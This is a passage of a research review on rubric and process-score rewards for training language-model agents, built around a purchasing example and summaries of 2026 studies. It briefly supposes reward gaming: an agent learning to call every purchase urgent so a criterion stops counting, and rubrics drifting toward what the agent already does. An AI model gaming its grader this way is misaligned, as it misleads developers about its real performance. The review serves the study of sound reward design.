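The simplest way to combine the signals is to add them. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did this for planners with limited resources. In one simulation, the agent decided on which days to issue a limited number of heat warnings. In two others, it assigned monitoring devices to new mothers. At each step, a language model wrote five candidate rules, such as issuing a warning above 105°F if at least three warnings remain. A small trained network chose one, and the language model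 acted on it.

Tec and colleagues combined a reward for the simulated result, such as fewer hospital admissions, with a process score for the rule. A language-model judge scored the rule by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether it was enough to predict the best action, whether it explained why it applied now, and whether it was compatible with the action taken. The third question contributed nothing because the answer was always yes. When the researchers removed the process score from the heat-warning task, the rules became vaguer, but the simulated results stayed about the same or improved slightly.

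Forty people surveyed tended to prefer this agent's explanations to those of an ordinary reasoning agent. The survey did not include the version trained without the rule score, so it cannot show how much the score contributed.

For a purchase, a larger process term can help more but can also do more harm. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of up to 1,500 to the money saved. If the grader correctly gives the whole bonus to B, the gap between the suppliers grows from 2,000 to 3,500, and telling them apart takes about 188 orders from A instead of 576. If the grader wrongly gives it to A, the gap shrinks to 500 and the number of orders rises to 9,216. Even a grader that is always wrong cannot reverse the ranking in the long run, because the bonus is smaller than the gap. But a developer rarely knows the gap in advance, and the bonus does not reduce how much the costs vary by luck.

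The developer could instead use the process score as a gate, so that the outcome counts only if the decision meets a minimum standard. The Brier reward is never above zero, so giving zero to a decision that fails the standard would give it a perfect score. In the comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues gave an unreadable answer −1 under the Brier rule and −8 under the log rule, so that it never scored better than the worst readable forecast. Multiplying a negative reward by a process score also rewards a worse process, because a higher process score makes the product more negative.

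Any rule that ignores losses when the agent's process was good must also stop rewarding lucky gains. Suppose the grader passes an order from A. If the developer then counts the 10,000 saved by a punctual delivery but ignores the loss from a late one, A appears to be 8,000 better than B.

### Breaking ties between outcomes

Process scores are especially useful when the outcomes are all the same. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that search the web to answer questions requiring several facts. The main reward measured how closely the wording of an answer matched the correct answer. In 41% to 48% of groups, every rollout earned the same reward, so the agent could learn nothing from the outcome.

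Liu and colleagues added a process score to the main reward. A judge compared pairs of rollouts on two criteria at a time, such as whether the agent stopped searching when it had enough evidence. Each rollout's score was its average result in these comparisons. The researchers subtracted the group's average from each score and multiplied the result by 0.1 before adding it to the reward. This gave the agent something to learn from in 32% to 42% of the tied groups. It worked best when every answer was wrong, since some failed searches were more promising than others.

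| Model size (parameters) | Outcome only | Tied groups discarded | Process score added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 55.6% | 56.1% | 59.6% |
| 8 billion | 56.9% | 56.7% | 61.1% |
| 14 billion | 60.8% | 59.1% | 62.8% |

The figures are average accuracy on four sets of questions. The model that judged the process also judged these answers, which could inflate the gains, but the pattern was the same with a different judge. The share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose by only 1.5 to 2.0 points. A weight of 0.1 worked best of the four tested, though all four beat training on outcomes alone.

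A tie-break suits these questions because a correct answer is correct regardless of luck. It would help a purchasing agent less. It could separate two rollouts that both bought from B for 50,000, one after reading A's delivery record and the other by guessing. But when A delivers on time, ordering from A beats ordering from B by 10,000, and a small process score would hardly affect that comparison.

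### Using outcomes to choose the criteria

Liu and colleagues also used outcomes to decide which criteria to keep. A language model compared the best rollout for a question with the worst and with the runner-up, then drafted criteria to explain the differences. The system kept a draft only if its scores varied across the rollouts and correlated with answer quality. Once enough drafts had accumulated, the model merged them into general criteria for use on other questions. The system later dropped any criterion that no longer distinguished between rollouts or no longer correlated with good answers.

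Keeping and reusing criteria seems to matter. A version that discarded each criterion after one question was 1.0 to 2.7 points less accurate. Another version used fixed rubrics written separately for each question, in the style of Gunjal and colleagues. With the largest model, it did 4.1 points worse than training on outcomes alone.

For decisions under uncertainty, using outcomes to set the criteria has an advantage over adding them to the reward. The costs of many orders determine the criteria, so one lucky delivery changes the rubric only slightly instead of directly rewarding a bad decision. The grader can then score each new order without knowing its result. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on such decisions.

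The main obstacle is the number of orders required. Suppose half a firm's past orders went to A and half to B, and a criterion perfectly identifies the better choice. B is cheaper by 2,000 on average, but the costs of all the orders together have a standard deviation of 17,000, so the correlation between meeting the criterion and saving money is only

1,000/17,000 ≈ 0.06.

That would take about 1,150 orders to reach two standard errors. In a single group of eight rollouts, chance alone typically produces correlations of nearly 0.4 in either direction, so a test on one group, like the one for Liu and colleagues' drafts, would keep or discard criteria almost at random.

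General criteria make it easier to collect enough outcomes. A firm can pool results from orders for steel, packaging and software to test "weighted the cost of a delay by its probability", whereas "checked A's delivery record" applies only to orders from A. The developer should also choose the criteria on older orders and check them on later ones, because a model that is given the outcomes can always write a criterion that the bad orders fail.

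## Decisions the rubric was not written for

An agent will sooner or later face a decision that nobody had in mind when writing its rubric. A rubric has good coverage if it still scores the things that matter across a wide range of decisions. Developers usually gain coverage at the expense of specificity, which is how closely a criterion fits one kind of decision, or the reverse. With the criterion "Checked A's delivery record", for example, a grader knows exactly what to look for, but the criterion is useless when the firm buys from another supplier. "Weighted the cost of a delay by its probability" suits almost any purchase, but the grader has to work out what counts as a delay and what it costs.

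### Measurements of specificity and coverage

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics that several methods produced for judging chatbot answers. The most general rubric had four criteria, and on average 82% of them applied to a given request. The narrowest had 20, of which 3% applied, or fewer than one per request.

The evidence is mixed on whether narrow criteria make graders more consistent. When one grader judged the same pairs of answers five times, its verdict varied on 14% of pairs with the narrow rubric and 28% with the general one. But three different graders agreed with each other less on the narrow rubric (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on the general one (0.58). This may be partly because they had to score every answer on every criterion, so most of their scores on the narrow rubric were for criteria that didn't apply. The two rubrics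 also came from different methods, so they differed in more than specificity.

Graders can disagree even when a criterion applies and is worded specifically. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes an essential criterion that required an answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. One of two graders still gave a high rating to an answer that argued the opposite.

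Specific criteria are most clearly useful for telling good answers from bad ones. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had models choose between good and bad answers to medical questions using five general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or criteria that physicians had written for each question. The question-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy. The coarser criteria produced many ties because both answers often met them. But the test favoured specific criteria, because a model had written the bad answers to satisfy rubrics for other questions. A general criterion such as completeness might work better on answers that are bad in more ordinary ways.

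General criteria also depend more on the grader's own ability. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), graders' scores were further from the consensus when they had no answer key. Reasoning for longer then brought them closer to it, though it had made little difference elsewhere in the study. Graders without a rubric in the study could also be very consistent simply because they gave nearly every answer the same score.

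### An emergency purchase

Suppose a firm's rubric for ordinary purchases gives 3 points for comparing three quotes, 3 for checking the supplier's references, 2 for ordering the right part and 2 for staying within budget. Then a pump fails and stops the production line, which costs 5,000 an hour. The firm's regular dealer has the right pump in stock for 8,000 and can deliver it two hours after the order.

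One agent orders from the dealer at once. Another spends four hours collecting quotes and checking references, which on average would bring the price down to 6,000, and then waits two hours for delivery. Their expected costs are

order at once: 8,000 + 2 × 5,000 = 18,000

compare first: 6,000 + 6 × 5,000 = 36,000

Comparing first has an expected loss of 18,000. Six hours of idleness cost 30,000, so even a free pump would not have justified the wait. Yet the rubric gives 10 points to the agent that compared first and 4 to the one that ordered at once. If both were rollouts in the same training batch, the update would reinforce comparing first while the line sits idle.

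The rubric fails here in three ways. The references criterion doesn't apply to a dealer the firm has used for years, but the grader scores it anyway. The rubric has no criterion for the cost of delay. And the quotes criterion rewards behaviour that is sensible in a routine purchase but makes this decision worse.

Each fault needs a different repair. The table shows the repairs applied one after another. The new criterion on delay is worth 3 points. The last repair replaces "compared three quotes" with "sought further quotes only while the likely saving exceeded the cost of waiting".

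| Rubric | Order at once | Compare first |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 4 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| References criterion removed | 4 out of 7 | 7 out of 7 |
| Delay criterion added | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Quotes criterion rewritten | 10 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 |

Removing the inapplicable criterion leaves the ranking wrong, and adding the missing one produces only a tie. The reversed criterion does the most damage because it gives points to the wrong agent and withholds them from the right one. It is also hard to notice because the grader can apply it easily.

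Inapplicable and missing criteria have both occurred in practice. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) examines instructions that agents had learned from earlier tasks. One was a checklist for every task regardless of what the task involved, and another required a summary file from every run. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) traces one of its errors to the lack of a criterion for whether an answer performed the task at all.

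For familiar decisions, a developer can check criteria against known preferences and find many that don't reliably favour the better answer. Roy and colleagues note that length can distinguish many pairs of answers, but people prefer the longer one only about half the time. They kept only criteria that favoured the preferred answer often enough, which raised graders' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. But this check needs examples of the kind of decision being graded, so it would not have caught the problem with the quotes criterion before the first emergency.

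### A rubric for battlefield decisions

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a military benchmark, shows how narrow a published rubric can be. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945 and scored the quality of each decision out of 10: up to 3 points for choosing the priority targets, 3 for allocating forces, 2 for timing, and 2 for protecting one's own troops.

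These criteria suit a commander planning an attack. Suppose the best decision were instead to arrange a truce so that both sides could evacuate their wounded. A grader might give full marks for timing and for protecting troops, but none for targets or for forces committed. The right decision would then score 4 out of 10, less than a mediocre attack.

The rubric also has no criterion for gathering information. In one test, Li and colleagues removed 20% to 80% of the sentences describing a scenario and reported that models oversimplified instead of becoming more cautious. A model that responded by sending out scouts would have had no obvious way to earn points for it. The benchmark scores compliance with the laws of war separately.

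A poor fit between the rubric and the decision could also be mistaken for poor performance by the model. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.93 out of 1 in wars between states but 0.75 in hybrid conflicts, where it is often unclear who is fighting. Li and colleagues attribute such declines to the models, but the rubric may also suit hybrid conflicts less well. They compared graders with human experts on legal judgments, so that comparison cannot show how much each explanation contributes to the decline.

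### General principles with specific criteria beneath them

One remedy is a short list of principles that apply to every decision, with specific criteria beneath them. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria that are valid only for a particular task from criteria grounded in principles or professional standards, which stay the same across tasks. In purchasing, the principle could be "kept inquiring only while the answer was worth the time and money". Beneath it would come "compared three quotes" for routine orders and "ordered as soon as it had confirmed the part" for emergencies. The grader would score the principle and treat the specific criteria as the usual evidence for it, so an agent that satisfied the principle in another way could earn full marks.

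Even the names of the principles seem to help graders agree. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), graders that each wrote their own rubric barely agreed. Giving them only a shared list of dimension names more than doubled their agreement. Having one model write the whole rubric for the others had mixed effects. Agreement is a limited test, however, because graders could all assume that a careful buyer gets three quotes and all be wrong.

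Li and colleagues provide some evidence that checklists make models' legal judgments more accurate. Military law experts turned broad legal principles, such as proportionality, into checklists. Five models then judged 27 scenarios both with the checklists and with only their own legal judgment. The models matched the experts' verdicts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without them. They wrongly reported a violation in 6.2% of lawful decisions with the checklists and 20.0% without them.

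The grader has both the principle and the checklist for familiar types of decision, but only the principle for new types. The sample suggests, though it is small, that accuracy on new types may be closer to the lower figure, which may still be better than confidently applying the wrong checklist.

### Rubrics written for each decision

*EvoRS* (2026) describes how developers moved from broad principles to rubrics for each task, and then to rubrics that change during training. Experiments by Gunjal and colleagues favoured separate rubrics over one generic list. A rubric written for the broken pump could include the hourly cost of the idle line, which a general purchasing rubric could not.

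Writing such rubrics by hand is slow. One of the tests in *Autorubric* uses 65 research questions with 931 criteria, about 14 per question, which researchers drafted from reference materials and then reviewed. A firm cannot do this for every order, so a language model would have to write most of the rubrics.

Dhole found that a model's rubrics matched human ones poorly when it saw only the question, and better when it also saw rubrics for similar questions. In purchasing, the danger is that a search for similar rubrics matches only the item. A search for "buy a replacement pump" would probably return rubrics for routine pump orders, along with their criterion about three quotes. The search would also need to match the structure of the decision, such as a high cost of waiting.

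*From Cases to Criteria* (2026) shows that example rubrics can transfer poorly to a new field. It used past rubrics for general tasks to help a model write rubrics for medical questions. The new rubrics matched only about 15% of the experts' criteria, about the same as without examples. One way of using the examples raised accuracy in choosing between good and bad answers from 41.4% to 44.8%, while another lowered it slightly. The researchers suggest that experts in different fields follow different professional standards.

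*EvoLM* (2026) is more encouraging. It trained a model to write rubrics for general tasks, then tested it on health questions and long research tasks. The model's criteria agreed with experts' judgments better than GPT-4.1's did, although its training had included no research tasks of this kind. The first study checked whether the criteria themselves matched the experts', while *EvoLM* checked whether they ranked answers as the experts' rubrics did. Ranking matters more for training, and different criteria can produce the same ranking.

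*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) notes that a grader cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks, but argues that the main difficulty is choosing which candidate criteria to keep. Generating more criteria may therefore not solve the problem. A model asked for 50 criteria for the pump order might well include one about delay, then discard it in favour of more familiar ones.

### Rubrics revised during training

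A rubric can also become unsuitable because the agent changes. *RARE* (2026) tracked the initial criteria used to train a model to write video scripts. As training went on, all eight attempts at a task earned full credit on more and more of these criteria, which then no longer distinguished between attempts. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) improved the software around an agent instead of its weights. With a fixed rubric, results on new tasks fell further and further behind results on the tasks used for tuning. The gap stayed smaller when the rubric changed along with the agent.

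*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) writes new criteria after seeing each set of attempts. One model reads the attempts and writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5, a second model marks each attempt, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. The model that writes the criteria is trained too, partly with the reward

R = Σ wₘv̄ₘ(1 − v̄ₘ) / Σ wₘ,

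where wₘ is the weight of criterion m and v̄ₘ is the share of attempts that meet it. A criterion contributes most when half the attempts meet it, and nothing when all or none do.

This reward is the same for a good criterion and its reverse. If four of eight attempts at the pump order compare quotes first and four order at once, "compared three quotes" and "ordered at once" both contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that swapping every yes and no leaves the reward unchanged. They therefore add a second reward. They apply the new criteria to other answers whose ranking they already know, and reward the writer for reproducing that ranking. A developer could rank simulated purchases by expected loss for this purpose. But an unforeseen type of decision has no ranked examples, so the second reward protects least against reversed criteria in the cases where the developer most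 needs that protection.

DynamicRubric, using an 8-billion-parameter model to write the criteria, trained better models than a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. Tencent now uses a model trained this way to answer questions in WeChat's search service. In live tests there, people searched more and stayed longer, which is evidence that they liked the answers, but not that the answers led to better decisions.

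In Guan, Hu and colleagues' *EvoRubric* (2026), a single model answers questions and writes criteria for judging the answers. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that are wrong or redundant. The method drops any added criterion that every answer satisfies but always keeps a fixed base rubric. The table gives average scores on five tests in medicine, writing and science.

| Rubric | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
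|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Updated by a separate, untrained model | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| *EvoRubric* | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Guan and colleagues found that updating the rubric barely helped unless the model also learned to write better criteria. They trained a separate model for each field and tested it in that field, so the gains are not evidence that updating a rubric works for a new kind of decision.

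*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a criterion is necessary by generating good answers that violate it, editing them to satisfy it, and comparing the two versions. For the pump, the developer would take a record in which the agent ordered immediately and add three quotes and the hours needed to collect them. If the edited decision is worse, the developer should remove the criterion. This is the most promising of these methods for finding reversed criteria, provided that whoever compares the versions counts the added hours against the edited one, which a program can do in a simulation. The method improved rubrics and the models trained with them, but the published results do not cover decisions with known expected losses.

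### What changing the rubric costs

Scores are hard to compare over time when the criteria change. If the agent averages 0.7 in March and 0.7 in June under different rubrics, it may have improved, stayed the same or become worse. A developer can measure expected loss on a fixed set of test decisions and use the rubric scores only for training. *RARE* compares rubrics by training two copies of the same model for 20 steps, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric. The revised rubric gave better results.

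Criteria can also drift towards what the agent already does. *DecoEvo*, a method that revises an agent's written instructions and its rubric together, warns that choosing revisions by the agent's score can just make the rubric easier to satisfy. Instead, it checks whether the rubric covers the task's requirements and distinguishes between answers.

A rubric that distinguishes between attempts can still leave out an action that none of them takes. If all eight attempts compare quotes before ordering the pump, the criterion "ordered at once" adds nothing to DynamicRubric's reward, and if one attempt orders at once, the criterion adds only 0.11. The model can earn more reward by writing criteria about smaller differences, such as how clearly the agent worded its requests for quotes.

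The danger is greater when the rubric's writer has the same blind spots as the agent. Guan and colleagues' system writes four sets of criteria for each question and favours the set whose scores agree best with the others'. If the model treats three quotes as necessary for any prudent purchase, all four sets may reward getting them, and the frozen copy will probably approve. Criteria written by a model from a different family might not reward this. Selecting criteria by outcomes, as Liu and colleagues do, could also help, because the cost of an idle line doesn't depend on any model's assumptions.

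Changing the rubric during training can also take more computation. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate method that trains the rubric writer and the agent against each other, needs about 80 grader calls per training step, compared with 32 for a fixed rubric from experts.

### Marking a criterion as not applicable

A simpler remedy lets the grader mark a criterion as not applicable and leave it out of the total:

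r = Σ aⱼwⱼcⱼ / Σ aⱼwⱼ,

where aⱼ is 1 if criterion j applies and 0 if it doesn't. The rest is the usual weighted score. In the truce example, leaving out targets and forces would raise the score from 4 out of 10 to 4 out of 4.

Which criteria apply should be decided before the grader reads the agent's work. Otherwise an agent could learn to call every purchase urgent so that the quotes criterion no longer counted. Roy and colleagues judge applicability from the request alone, which avoids this problem. But they use the result to describe rubrics and do not test whether reweighting improves a training reward.

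Reweighting can also leave too little to score. If the grader drops both quotes and references from the pump rubric, the agents tie at 4 out of 4, and the reward does not reflect a difference of 18,000. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns that minor criteria with equal weights can together outweigh an essential one. Removing criteria can make this worse, because the remaining ones then determine the whole score. A developer could use a score in training only when the remaining criteria hold a minimum share of the original weight, perhaps half. The pump score would not qualify, because only 4 of the 10 points remain.

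### Referring the decision to a person

A person can review a decision when its score is withheld, but it is hard to recognise which decisions need review. *Judging the Judges* suggests that disagreement between graders would often be a misleading signal. In four training runs with two graders each, the system discarded 25% of 25,600 rollouts because the graders disagreed, which would leave about 6,500 cases for someone to review. In 99.6% of them the same grader gave the higher score, so the disagreements mostly showed that it was more lenient and were little evidence of whether the task was unusual.

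Graders can also agree on a wrong score. Any two competent graders would give the pump decisions scores of 4 and 10 under the original rubric. The task itself would provide better signals that the rubric doesn't fit, such as a high cost per hour, a choice the firm cannot undo, or a large share of criteria that don't apply. A developer would still have to think of these signals in advance.

Referring each new type of decision, rather than each rollout, would save work. A buyer who sees the first emergency could write criteria for all later ones, and training could leave out emergencies until those criteria are written. In live use, the agent should be able to order the pump without waiting for the grade. None of the studies above tests whether referral improves an agent's decisions on new types of problem.

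### Leaving out one type of decision

A developer can measure how well any of these remedies works by repeating the test against computed expected loss with one type of decision withheld. If the simulator produces routine orders, emergencies and long-term contracts, for example, the developer could withhold the emergencies. The person writing the rubric would see none of them, and nobody would use them to adjust the grader. The developer would then count how many pairs of emergency decisions the grader ranks correctly. Repeating this for each type would show which ones the rubric handles badly.

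Some types of decision are harder to grade than others, so the test needs a second rubric, written with emergencies included. Suppose, as an invented example, that a grader using the first rubric ranks 90% of pairs correctly on the types its writer saw and 60% on emergencies, while the second rubric raises the figure for emergencies to 85%. Then 25 points of the 30-point drop would come from leaving emergencies out of the first rubric, and 5 from emergencies being harder to grade.

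The developer should also compare each criterion's scores with expected loss. If agents that meet a criterion tend to have higher losses, the criterion has probably reversed, so that meeting it now indicates a worse decision. If its scores are unrelated to loss, it may not apply. If good and bad decisions get the same scores on every criterion, the rubric is missing a criterion. Testing more pairs of each type does not make up for testing few types, because a rubric that works for six kinds of purchase may still fail on a seventh.

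New types of decision can also differ from familiar ones only by degree. At an hourly cost of h, ordering the pump at once costs 8,000 + 2h and comparing first costs 6,000 + 6h, so comparing is better only when h is below 500. The developer could raise h gradually from zero to find the point at which the rubric begins to rank the decisions wrongly. For the original purchasing rubric, that point would be 500, because it scores comparing higher at every value of h.

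A longer version would use the rubric to train an agent on the other types, then measure the agent's expected loss on emergencies. The agent might do better than its rubric, for example by applying what it learned about the cost of delays in routine orders, or it might keep collecting three quotes in every emergency.

Nobody appears to have run this test with expected loss as the standard. *From Cases to Criteria* comes closest by moving from general tasks to medicine, but its standards were experts' criteria and a choice between good and bad answers. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) holds out whole rubrics when testing essay graders, and in its hardest setting the essays are new too. Because the grader receives the new rubric, the test shows whether it can apply unfamiliar criteria. It doesn't show whether a rubric suits a task it wasn't written for. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out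 Tasks?* states that its tests stay within one type of task, for example by training on some spreadsheets and testing on others.
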